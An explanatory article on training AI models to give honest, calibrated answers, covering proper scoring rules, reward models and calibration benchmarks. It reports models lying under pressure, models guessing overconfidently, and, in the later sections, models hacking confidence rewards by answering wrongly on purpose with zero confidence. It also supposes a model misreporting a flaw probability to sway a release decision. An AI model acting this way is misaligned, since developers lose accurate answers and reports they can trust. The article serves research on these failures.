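# Eliciting truthful answers from AI systems that people cannot check: scoring rules, reward models and weak evaluators

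## Honesty, calibration and proper scoring rules

Developers train an AI system largely by rewarding some of its answers more than others, which requires someone to judge the answers. This is easy when people know the right answer, but harder when the system knows more than its judges. Rewarding answers that look right may then teach the system to produce such answers even when they are false or it doesn't believe them. Researchers therefore look for rewards under which a system does best by stating what it believes, with the confidence it has. The theory behind this research is much older than language models. By the middle of the twentieth century, weather forecasters and statisticians had worked out how to score forecasts so that forecasters do best by reporting their true beliefs, provided the outcome is eventually observed.

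Suppose a company asks a strong AI model whether a program contains a security flaw. The model has read the code and believes, with probability 0.9, that it does. The person asking cannot tell whether there is a flaw. The company wants the model to answer "yes, 90 per cent", so it needs a reward that makes this the model's best reply.

### Truthful, honest, calibrated

An answer is *truthful* if it states the actual state of affairs, and *honest* if it states what the system's own model of the world treats as most probable. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines both terms formally in this way and discusses a code-checking case close to this one. Under these definitions, "Yes, there is a flaw" is equally honest whether the system gives a flaw a probability of 0.9 or 0.51.

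A system is *calibrated* if a fraction q of the claims it makes with confidence q are true. For example, if it calls a hundred programs flawed with 90 per cent confidence, about ninety of them should have a flaw. Unlike truth and honesty, which apply to single answers, calibration applies only to a collection of answers.

Truth, honesty and calibration can each occur without the other two. Suppose the model is 90 per cent confident that a program has the flaw but tells the company "no flaw, 60 per cent", and does the same for every program in a batch that is entirely clean. Every answer is true, but none is honest. The model is not calibrated either, because the claims it made at 60 per cent came true every time. Now suppose the model reports its beliefs faithfully, but only half of the programs it flags at 90 per cent have a flaw. When it flags a clean program, its answer is honest but false,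 and the model is still not calibrated.

Calibration without truth or honesty is the easiest case to produce. If half of the programs the company sends contain a flaw, a model can answer "flaw, 50 per cent" for every program, including those it correctly believes are clean. The model is perfectly calibrated because its 50 per cent claims are true half the time. But its answers about those clean programs are false and dishonest, and the company learns nothing about any particular program.

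*Truthful AI* (2021), a paper on standards for AI speech, calls a system "undeluded" if its beliefs are true. An honest system that is also undeluded is truthful, but an honest system with false beliefs sincerely states falsehoods. Honesty seems the fairer demand because, as Friedl and colleagues note, a system with limited knowledge can always be honest but cannot always be right.

*Truthful AI* doubts that anyone could police honesty directly, because it is hard to check. A developer could build a system so opaque that nobody could apply the concept of belief to it. Training could also favour opacity if systems got more reward by lying freely. And a system strictly forbidden to contradict its own beliefs might come to believe convenient falsehoods. The paper therefore prefers a standard of truth, which, since nobody knows all the truths, takes the form of a ban on statements that are unacceptably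 likely to be false. This is sensible for many public uses of AI, but it does little for the company in the example, where only the model is in a position to estimate that likelihood.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that researchers can tell dishonesty from incompetence when they can see what a model takes to be true. Interpretability techniques, which read a model's internal states, sometimes show this. Where researchers have no such insight, the document calls honesty "operationally undefined".

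In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) use a behavioural substitute for a model's belief, namely the answer it gives when nothing pushes it to lie. They ask about each fact three times in neutral terms, add two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts, and record no belief if the replies are inconsistent. They then ask again in a setting where a false statement would be useful, such as drafting a press release, and compare the reply with the recorded belief. Another model converts each reply into a definite value so that a program can compare them. On a sample of 150 examples, the results agreed with hand labelling 86.4 per cent of the time.

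Among 27 models available in early 2025, those trained with more compute tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). Developers have since replaced those models, so the rates of lying are out of date, but the method still shows that researchers can measure honesty and accuracy separately and that improving one need not improve the other. However, the comparison would count a model as honest if it had a reason to hide flaws whichever question it was asked, because it would give the same false answer to the neutral question and the loaded one.

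### Rewards and reward models

The system in the example is a *language model*, a program with a vast number of adjustable settings that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text piece by piece, according to probabilities it computes from what came before. It acquires most of its knowledge by learning to predict text that people wrote. Developers often then train it further with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces answers, each answer receives a number called the *reward*, and an algorithm adjusts the settings to make highly rewarded kinds of answer more likely. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) expresses the aim as maximising the average of R(y, y\*), where y is the model's answer and y\* is the correct one. The formula does not include the model's beliefs, so training can affect honesty only through the reward.

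The simplest reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. In the running example, a model that assigns the flaw a probability of 0.9 has an expected reward of 0.9 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no", so the honest answer earns more on average. But the expected reward is the same 0.9 whether the model answers "yes, certainly" or "yes, at a guess". If "I don't know" earns nothing, even a model with no idea of the answer does better by guessing. Damani and colleagues argue that this reward encourages overconfident guessing.

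It also needs y\*, and nobody has an answer key for the company's program. One option is to have an *evaluator*, a person or another model, judge the answer. Human judgement is too slow and expensive to cover every answer used in training, so developers commonly collect a limited set of judgements and train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict them. The reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a number, which serves as the reward for answers that no human has seen. Developers can also use it after training, by having the language model write several answers and keeping the one with the highest number, a procedure known as best-of-N.

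A reward model's scores are thus derived from human judgments. The score for "yes, there is a flaw" depends on how people judged similar answers about similar code, and if those people tended to miss subtle flaws, the reward model has probably learned to miss them too. The later discussion of evaluators weaker than the model covers the consequences. The classical theory starts with an easier case, in which the true answer is eventually revealed and the only open question is how confident the forecaster really is.

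### The Brier rule and the logarithmic rule

Glenn Brier, of the United States Weather Bureau, complained in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that a forecaster may find it easier to study how different forecasts affect the score than to study the weather. He called this "hedging" or "playing the system". To remove the incentive for it, he proposed that forecasters state probabilities and be scored by the square of the error.

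A *scoring rule* is a formula that gives a number to a reported probability once the outcome is known. Write r for the reported probability of a flaw, and let x be 1 if the flaw exists and 0 if it does not. The Brier loss is

(r − x)²

and lower is better. (Brier himself added up the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so his version runs from 0 to 2 and is twice this one.) A scoring rule is *proper* if a reporter who works out the expected score from its own belief can do no better than to report that belief. It is *strictly proper* if every other report does worse.

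The proof for the Brier rule takes a few lines. Let q be what the model believes. It expects a loss of (1 − r)² with probability q and of r² with probability 1 − q, which makes

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)².

The first term on the right, q(1 − q), is the penalty for being uncertain, and the report does not affect it. The second is the penalty for reporting something other than the belief. It is zero when r = q and positive otherwise, so the rule is strictly proper.

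For the model in the example, q is 0.9. Reporting 0.9 gives an expected loss of 0.09, reporting 1 gives 0.10, and reporting 0.5 gives 0.25. The honest report has the lowest expected loss, but rounding 90 per cent up to certainty adds only 0.01. The added loss is the square of the difference between the report and q, so the Brier rule penalises large misreports heavily and small ones very little.

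The *logarithmic rule* gives a loss of −log r if the flaw exists and −log(1 − r) if it does not. The expected loss is −q log r − (1 − q) log(1 − r). Its derivative with respect to r is −q/r + (1 − q)/(1 − r), which is zero only at r = q, so this rule is also strictly proper. The two rules penalize extreme claims very differently. The table gives expected losses at a belief of 0.9, using natural logarithms. It also includes absolute error, the distance between report and outcome, which is the measure many people would think of first.

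| Reported probability | Brier loss | Logarithmic loss | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | **0.09** | **0.33** | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 0.098 | 0.47 | 0.108 |
| 1 | 0.10 | infinite | **0.10** |

Under the logarithmic rule, a reporter who claims certainty and is wrong receives an unlimited penalty. This strongly deters false certainty, but it causes difficulties when a single reward combines correctness and confidence, which is the subject of the next section.

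Absolute error is not a proper scoring rule. If the model believes an answer is true with probability q and reports r, its expected loss is q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r. This is a straight line in r, so the loss is lowest at one end. When q is 0.9, the loss is 0.9 − 0.8r, and the model does best to report 1. When q is below one half, it does best to report 0. A company that scored a model by absolute error would therefore train it to report certainty even when it was unsure.

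Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, derive a quick test for such cases. The test is to divide the rate at which the loss changes with r when the event does not happen by the rate when it does. For a proper rule, this ratio must equal −r/(1 − r) at every r. The Brier and logarithmic rules satisfy this condition. Absolute error gives a ratio of −1 at every r, which is correct only at r = 0.5.

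People do find such loopholes, given time. Bessler (1989) describes a laboratory experiment in which subjects made probability forecasts under an improper rule. Over many periods they behaved as the theory predicts, although inexperienced subjects could miss the best strategy at first. A bad rule can therefore look harmless in a short trial. Reinforcement learning gives a model many periods to find the loophole.

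### Why proper rules come from convex curves

There are infinitely many proper scoring rules, and the same kind of graph can describe all of them. It plots G(q), the reward that a reporter with belief q expects if it reports honestly, with losses turned into rewards so that higher is better. For the Brier rule, G(q) = −q(1 − q). Its graph is a shallow bowl, with a value of 0 at both ends, where the reporter is certain, and −0.25 in the middle, where it thinks both outcomes are equally likely.

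A function is convex if its graph bends upwards like this, so that a straight line touching it at any point never rises above it. John McCarthy stated the general connection between such functions and proper rules in 1956 for finite sets of outcomes, and Leonard Savage built it into the theory of subjective probability in 1971, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) recounts in a short history. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, gave the rigorous and fully general version. For a yes-or-no question, it states that a scoring rule is proper exactly when some convex function G produces its two rewards:

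- if the event happens: G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r)
- if it does not: G(r) − rG′(r)

Here G′(r) is the slope of the curve at r. If G is strictly convex, with no straight stretches, the rule is strictly proper. (The theorem sets aside rules with infinite penalties, except for an outcome to which the reporter gave probability zero.)

If we average the formulas over the possible outcomes, a reporter with belief q who reports r has an expected reward of G(r) + (q − r)G′(r). This is the height at q of the tangent to the curve G at r. Every tangent lies on or below the curve, and only the tangent at q meets the curve at q, so the reporter maximizes its expected reward by reporting its true belief.

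The tangents give the same numbers as before. A report of 1 corresponds to the tangent at the right-hand end of the bowl, which has a height of −0.10 at 0.9. A report of 0.5 corresponds to the flat tangent at the bottom, so the score is −0.25 whether or not the program has a flaw. At 0.9, only the tangent for a report of 0.9 touches the curve, at a height of −0.09.

The converse also holds, so every proper rule fits this description. For any fixed report, the expected reward is a weighted average of two fixed rewards, so it is a straight line when plotted against the reporter's belief. Under a proper rule, honest reporting earns the highest expected reward at every belief. The honest reporter's expected reward therefore follows the upper edge of all these lines, and the upper edge of a collection of straight lines is always convex.

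The gap between the curve and its tangent is the amount by which a misreport lowers the expected score, so small distortions lose more where the curve bends sharply. The Brier curve bends equally everywhere. The logarithmic curve bends in proportion to 1/(q(1 − q)), which is 4 at even odds, about 11 at 0.9 and about 101 at 0.99. Gneiting and Raftery connect this with decisions, because bending the curve near some probability gives weight to choices that depend on that probability. A company that would hold back a program at even a 1 per cent chance of a flaw has reason to prefer the logarithmic rule, since reports of 1 per cent and 3 per cent get almost the same score under the Brier rule.

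If the curve has straight stretches, the rule is proper but not strictly proper. Suppose the company gives a reward of 1 if the report is on the correct side of one half and 0 otherwise, which is the same as the plain reward for a correct answer. The expected reward for an honest report is then the larger of q and 1 − q, which gives a V-shaped curve. At a belief of 0.9, reports of 0.51, 0.9 and 1 all have an expected reward of 0.9, so the model has no reason either to misstate its confidence or to state it accurately.

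### How well current models are calibrated

The Brier rule can be used to measure models' predictions as well as reward them, and recent measurements show a wide gap between what models claim and what they achieve. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, each of which it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving, and state a probability for each. After an audit, 87 problems remained. The model's average stated probability was 0.617, but it solved 9 of the 87 (0.103), with proofs checked by computer.

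The model's Brier loss was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by saying 0.5 every time. Saying 0.103 every time would have scored about 0.093, though that figure of 0.103 could be chosen only in hindsight. The model's probabilities did carry some information, since a solved problem had a higher stated chance than an unsolved one about 71 per cent of the time. The model solved 2 of the 42 problems to which it gave a chance between 50 and 60 per cent, and 3 of the 8 to which it gave a chance between 80 and 90 per cent.

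The model chose the problems itself and kept only those it rated highly. This limits what we can learn from the study about lower probabilities, but it doesn't explain the result. A calibrated forecaster's claims at 0.6 come true 60 per cent of the time, even if we look only at its high claims.

Ordinary questions produce a milder form of the problem seen with open conjectures. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98 per cent confidence but was right about 82 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was better calibrated. By the formula above, a constant overstatement of 16 points adds only about 0.026 to the Brier loss, so a reader who looked only at the total could easily miss it.

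The total can mislead in other ways. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models from before the current generation and scored their stated confidence by the Brier rule. The evidence is thin for their conclusion that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated, since it and the supposedly better calibrated Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 0.103. The evidence for a spread across the whole group is stronger, since the worst model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

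Five of the fifteen had a Brier loss above 0.1875, the expected loss from guessing among four options and reporting 25 per cent confidence. The paper interprets this as poor calibration. But a model that is right half the time and always reports 50 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its loss is 0.25, which is also worse than guessing. The Brier loss depends on both calibration and how much the model knows, and comparing it with a fixed baseline does not separate the two. Jolliffe and Stephenson proved that, under any proper rule that averages scores over separate forecasts, different constant forecasts made without any skill get different expected scores, so no single score can serve as the baseline for zero skill.

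An overconfident model may still have accurate information about how likely it is to be right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information about accuracy inside models, which a simple linear readout can recover. The models' stated confidence varied along an almost unrelated internal direction. If this holds widely, a model that says "98 per cent" may be neither lying in any ordinary sense nor ignorant of its limits. Nothing in its training has tied the stated number to the internal one, and using a proper scoring rule in training is an obvious way to try to connect them.

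### What properness takes for granted

The proof that honesty is optimal rests on three assumptions, and the sections that follow take them away one by one.

A proper scoring rule scores a report against a *reference*, which needs to reveal the truth. Brier could check a rain forecast the next day. A company that asks a model whether a program has a security flaw may wait years for an attacker to expose one, and if none does, that is weak evidence that the program was clean. The company could instead use a reviewer's verdict as the reference. The algebra would be the same, with the verdict as x, but the best report would then be the probability of the verdict. If the model thinks that this reviewer has a 30 per cent chance of declaring a flaw, the Brier rule rewards it for saying 0.3, whatever it believes about the code.

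The proof also assumes that the reporter maximises the expected score. Carvalho (2015), in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, points out that this presumes the reporter is risk-neutral. Suppose the company pays 1 minus the Brier loss, and the reporter is risk-averse, valuing a payment by its square root. If it believes the probability is 0.9, its best report is about 0.83. People are often risk-averse. A language model may not maximise expected score at all, because training only makes well-rewarded answers more frequent on the training questions. Experiments are needed to establish whether it acts like a maximiser of expected score on new ones.

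Finally, the reporter must have no other stake in the report. Craig Boutilier, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, found that experts who care about the decision their forecast will inform usually have an incentive to misreport in order to influence it. Suppose the company releases the program whenever the reported chance of a flaw is 0.5 or less. If the model's own estimate is 0.9, reporting 0.5 worsens its expected Brier score by 0.16. If the release is worth more than that to the model, it does better to report 0.5, and the company releases a program that is probably flawed.

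## Training a model on its answer and its stated confidence

The company lacks an answer key, but for a while it can train the model on old programs whose flaws are already on record. It can also require the model to name the flaw, rather than just answer yes or no, and to say how confident it is that it has named the right one. The model's estimate of the chance that its answer is right, p, can then lie anywhere between 0 and 1, whereas on a yes-or-no question it would be at least 1/2 for the answer the model prefers.

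Brier's forecasters could not affect the weather, but a model that writes its own answer can always lower p, the probability that the answer is correct, by writing a worse one. Some reward functions give the model a higher expected reward for doing so.

### Why a plain reward pays for guessing

When a model gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, guessing earns more on average than saying "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this incentive explains many of the falsehoods that language models still state confidently.

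Kalai and colleagues begin their account with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Even if the text contains no errors, the model will fail to learn some facts because they follow no pattern and appear too rarely. In a simplified setting, they show that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases. But developers choose between models largely by their scores on public tests, and the vast majority of the popular tests that Kalai and colleagues surveyed count that answer as wrong.

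SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, shows the effect. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower, so ranking the two by accuracy alone would put it second.

The remedy is an old one from school exams, a penalty for errors. Choose a threshold t, the confidence below which the model ought to stay silent. Give 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The expected reward for answering is then

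p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is above t. With t at 0.75, an error costs 3 points. A model that is 90 per cent sure of the flaw expects 0.6 from naming it, and a model that is 60 per cent sure expects −0.6 and does better to abstain. Paying t for an abstention and nothing for an error creates the same incentive.

Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, since the right threshold depends on the use. A made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up load limit for a lift. When the penalty is stated, a model can guess if wrong answers carry no penalty and hold back if they do. GPT-5-mini was more accurate than o4-mini once the prompt spelled out the scoring.

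They also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered a question twice, checked whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. This reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. Scoring that openly rewarded abstention gave the developer a reason to keep it.

### How often leading models guess now

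Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, has published recent figures from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, its test of factual recall. The test's main score rises with right answers, falls with wrong ones and is unchanged by abstentions. A model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of one half for answering. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of questions a model did not get right where it gave a wrong answer rather than a partial answer or none.

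Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, have the lowest rate at present, 4 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at maximum effort, has the highest accuracy (79 per cent of questions right) and the highest main score (67). Those two figures imply that it gave wrong answers to about 12 per cent of questions, which is more than half of the questions it did not get right. When the benchmark came out a year earlier, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three of the models it tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

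Leading models therefore differ enormously in how readily they guess, but the hallucination rate is easy to misread. A model that is exactly 80 per cent sure of every answer, is right 80 per cent of the time and never abstains is perfectly calibrated and behaves as the main score rewards. Its hallucination rate is still 100 per cent, because all its failures are wrong answers rather than abstentions. Claude Fable 5.2 is a milder case, as it has a high rate but also the best accuracy and main score. A model that knows little can still have a low rate if it seldom answers, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the list, at 8 per cent.

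### Correctness minus Brier loss

A single threshold reveals only which side of t the model's confidence lies on. The company may want the number itself, since one customer will act on a 60 per cent suspicion and another needs near certainty. Damani and colleagues therefore ask the model for an answer and a confidence r, and reward both at once:

reward = x − (r − x)²,

where x is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

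It is not obvious that adding the two terms is safe, since a model might give up some accuracy to gain calibration. The algebra of the Brier rule settles the matter. The expected value of x is p, and the expected Brier loss is p(1 − p) + (r − p)². Subtracting gives

p − p(1 − p) − (r − p)² = p² − (r − p)².

Whatever answer the model gives, its expected reward is highest when r equals p, which makes the second term zero. The expected reward is then p², so an answer that is more likely to be correct always has a higher expected reward. If the model gives the login code a 0.6 chance of containing the flaw and the file parser 0.3, its expected reward is 0.36 for naming the login code and 0.09 for naming the parser. A deliberately absurd answer with zero confidence gets 0.

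RLCR gives a model little incentive to find a better answer on very hard questions, though it never favors a worse one. Raising p, the probability that the answer is correct, from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17 to the expected reward, but raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03. A plain correctness reward would add 0.1 in both cases.

### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, in which the model has to combine facts from two paragraphs mixed in with irrelevant ones. They removed one of the two key paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The model reasoned, answered, wrote an analysis of what might be wrong with its answer, and then stated its confidence. For comparison, they also trained Qwen2.5-7B on correctness alone, and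 trained a second model to predict when this version was right.

To measure *expected calibration error*, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence, found the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averaged the gaps, weighted by group size. The right-hand columns show averages over six other sets of questions, on which the models were not trained.

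| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR cut the calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar questions, correctness training worsened calibration, while RLCR roughly halved the error. The results were similar on mathematics, where the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 at almost equal accuracy, and with two other small models. Most of the improvement came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues instead prompted the correctness-trained model to analyse its doubts, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

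Most of RLCR's improvement in Brier loss is what a model would get from learning how often it is right on average, and a smaller part comes from telling good answers from bad ones. The correctness-trained model gave 90 to 100 per cent confidence almost everywhere, so its Brier loss of 0.37 is simply its error rate. A model with RLCR's accuracy that always gave 62 per cent confidence would have a Brier loss of about 0.235, and RLCR reached 0.21. The RLCR model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one about 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent, or chance, for the correctness-trained model.

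The averages for unfamiliar questions hide the RLCR model's poor calibration on some of the sets. On SimpleQA, it was right 12 per cent of the time and had a calibration error of 0.34, which must be mostly overconfidence because accuracy was so low. On a set of common-sense questions, it was right 91 per cent of the time and had an error of 0.30, which must be mostly underconfidence. The model seems to have carried a middling confidence from its training questions to questions that were much harder or much easier. The correctness-trained model had an error of 0.09 on the common-sense set, but only because its usual near-certainty suited easy questions.

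A model's stated confidence can be useful even when it is imperfect. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and found that a vote weighted by stated confidence produced more right answers than a simple majority vote.

### When a deliberate error pays

The Brier loss alone is a bad reward for a model that chooses its own answers. When the model states its confidence honestly, its expected reward is −p(1 − p), where p is the probability that its answer is correct. This reaches its maximum of 0 both when p is 1 and when p is 0, so the model can get as much reward by writing nonsense and reporting zero confidence as by answering correctly with full confidence, and writing nonsense is easier. When Damani and colleagues tried this reward on a model that had already learned to answer well, its accuracy fell to zero. The model gave empty or trivial answers with confidence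 0, which made it perfectly calibrated.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this *confidence reward hacking*: the model answers wrongly on purpose, with low confidence, because the reward pays better for it. A correctness term does not always prevent it. If the logarithmic loss replaces the Brier loss in the RLCR formula, the expected reward at honest confidence is

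p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p).

The expected reward for a best attempt with honest confidence is negative whenever p is below about 0.65, while a deliberate error with confidence near zero receives a reward near zero. A model that gives its best answer a 60 per cent chance of being correct would therefore score higher by writing gibberish and stating near-zero confidence. The table shows the expected reward for the honest best attempt.

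| Chance of being right | Correctness − Brier loss | Correctness − 2 × Brier loss | Correctness − logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (deliberate error) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

The middle column is easy to misuse because Brier's original 1950 formula gives twice the loss used in the RLCR reward. If a developer subtracted Brier's version from a correctness reward of 1, the model would get a higher expected reward for failing deliberately than for giving its best answer on every question where its chance of being right was below one half.

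Damani and colleagues built a guessing game to test whether a model would exploit the loophole. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. With the Brier term, it predicted correctly 34.4 per cent of the time. With the logarithmic term, it gave the invalid answer almost every time and was never right. The same logarithmic reward did not cause this failure on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5 per cent, slightly below RLCR's.

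Another option is to prevent the confidence reward from affecting the answer. Damani and colleagues tested a version that first trained the model to answer, then used the Brier reward to adjust only how it wrote its analysis and confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0 per cent and the calibration error was 0.08. Two earlier methods also concentrate on confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* uses a logarithmic reward with its extremes cut off, and *ConfTuner* trains the model directly, without reinforcement learning, to reduce a version of the Brier loss. Tan and colleagues point out that neither is designed to improve the answers. That may be acceptable to a developer who is happy with a model's answers and wants only honest confidences.

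### What makes a scheme safe

Tan and colleagues worked out exactly which rewards leave no room for this kind of hacking. Let f(r) be the reward for a right answer stated with confidence r, and g(r) the reward for a wrong one. With f and g smooth, a scheme is safe if it meets three conditions:

- f′(r)/(r − 1) = g′(r)/r at every r between 0 and 1
- this common value is never positive
- at the lowest confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one: f(0) ≥ g(0)

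The first condition is another form of Jolliffe and Stephenson's ratio test, and the two conditions together make the scheme proper. The second also ensures that stating more confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises the reward for a wrong one. If the common value is negative everywhere, honesty and effort are strictly better than anything else.

The third condition deals with deliberate errors. When the model reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward changes with p at the rate f(p) − g(p). As confidence grows, f never falls and g never rises, so this difference is smallest at p = 0. If a right answer gets at least as much reward as a wrong one at zero confidence, it does so at every confidence level, and choosing an answer that is more likely to be right never lowers the expected reward.

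The check for hacking therefore only requires comparing f(0) with g(0). Under RLCR both are 0, so the scheme only just passes. Doubling the Brier term lowers f(0) to −1, and the scheme fails. With the logarithmic term, f(0) is minus infinity, which no finite bonus for correctness can offset. Setting a minimum stated confidence solves this problem. Tan and colleagues gave the logarithmic loss a weight of about 0.19, which makes the scheme safe for any confidence above 1 in 203, and found no sign of hacking.

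Tan and colleagues' theory also connects RLCR with the penalties of Kalai and colleagues. The model can be treated as facing the same question under every threshold t at once, with some thresholds weighted more than others. If it states confidence r, it answers wherever t is below r and abstains elsewhere. Tan and colleagues prove that any such mixture of thresholds is safe, and that every safe scheme is such a mixture plus fixed amounts for right and wrong answers. If threshold t has weight 2(1 − t), a right answer earns 2r − r² and a wrong one −r², which is the RLCR reward. This makes it easier to see why honesty maximizes expected reward. An overconfident model answers at some thresholds where its expected reward is negative, an underconfident one abstains at some where it is positive, and a model that answers wrongly on purpose gives up all the positive expected rewards.

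### Hacking on ordinary questions

Damani and colleagues found hacking with a mixed reward only in their guessing game. Tan and colleagues looked for it in ordinary training, mainly with Qwen 2.5 (3B) Instruct, an even smaller model. The table shows that model's accuracy after training with each of four rewards, on two sets of mathematics problems and two versions of HotpotQA.

| Questions | Correctness only | Correctness − Brier (RLCR) | Correctness − 2 × Brier | Correctness − logarithmic |
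|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath, easy | 95.4% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 93.9% |
| BigMath, hard | 32.3% | 31.2% | 31.9% | 27.5% |
| DeepMath, easy | 53.1% | 51.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepMath, hard | 41.9% | 39.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| HotpotQA with paragraphs removed, easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 20.2% |
| HotpotQA with paragraphs removed, hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| HotpotQA | 65.7% | 65.0% | 65.1% | 64.7% |

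On DeepMath, the model stopped solving problems, and by the end of such runs it could reply "Unknown" with confidence 0. On HotpotQA with paragraphs removed, it gave up more often on hard questions. Doubling the Brier term reduced its accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. The HotpotQA result is more worrying because a developer who watched only overall accuracy might attribute the loss to the difficulty of the questions, or might not notice it at all if accuracy on easy questions was rising at the same time.

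Incentives alone do not predict where a model gives up on problems. The model solved barely a third of the hard BigMath problems, so under the logarithmic reward it should have abandoned most of them, yet it lost only five points there. This may be because models learn habits for a whole set of questions. On DeepMath, accuracy was near or below one half at every level of difficulty, so giving up on every problem earned more reward than trying to solve them. On BigMath, the model nearly always solved the easy problems, which kept the habit of answering worthwhile. Tan and colleagues leave the question open. A later section covers how faithfully trained models follow such incentives.

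Meeting the three conditions does not guarantee good results either. Tan and colleagues tested several safe schemes that penalise overconfidence and underconfidence to different degrees, which matters when a model cannot calibrate itself perfectly and must err in one direction. As expected, schemes that were gentler on overconfidence mostly produced more overconfident models. But one of the more cautious schemes, though provably safe from hacking, led to only 33.1 per cent accuracy on easy DeepMath problems, compared with 53.1 per cent when training rewarded correctness alone. This scheme gives r for a right answer and r + log(1 − r) for a wrong one, where r is the stated confidence. If a model has a 40 per cent chance of success, its expected reward for an honest attempt is only about 0.09, compared with 0.16 under RLCR and 0.40 under the plain reward. Such a small reward may have been too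 weak a signal to learn from.

### Several answers at once

If the model gives a single answer with a confidence of 0.5, the company doesn't know how likely the other possible answers are. RLCR helps only partly. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question, the confidences for incompatible answers often added up to more than 1 on unfamiliar material.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the model to list several different answers in one reply, each with its own confidence. A model might name the login code at 0.5, the parser at 0.3 and the file upload at 0.1. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier loss across the list. Because the losses are averaged but the right answers are counted in full, this reward gives the model a stronger incentive than RLCR does to include an answer that might be right.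 In a list of three, an answer with a 10 per cent chance of being right adds 0.07 to the expected reward, compared with 0.01 for a lone answer under RLCR.

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with lists of three and compared it with a single-answer RLCR model that they sampled three times. The results depended on the task:

- In medical diagnosis, where several conditions can fit the same symptoms, the average number of right diagnoses per list rose from 0.65 to 0.77. The first diagnosis on the list was right less often, 43 per cent of the time against 55, though its confidence was just as well calibrated.
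- In programming, the model found 1.38 distinct working programs per task instead of 0.89, and used about half as much text. Its first program worked 48 per cent of the time, up from 27.
- On HotpotQA with paragraphs removed, the right answer appeared on the list for 27 per cent of questions, up from 22, but the calibration error of the first answer grew from 0.13 to 0.31.

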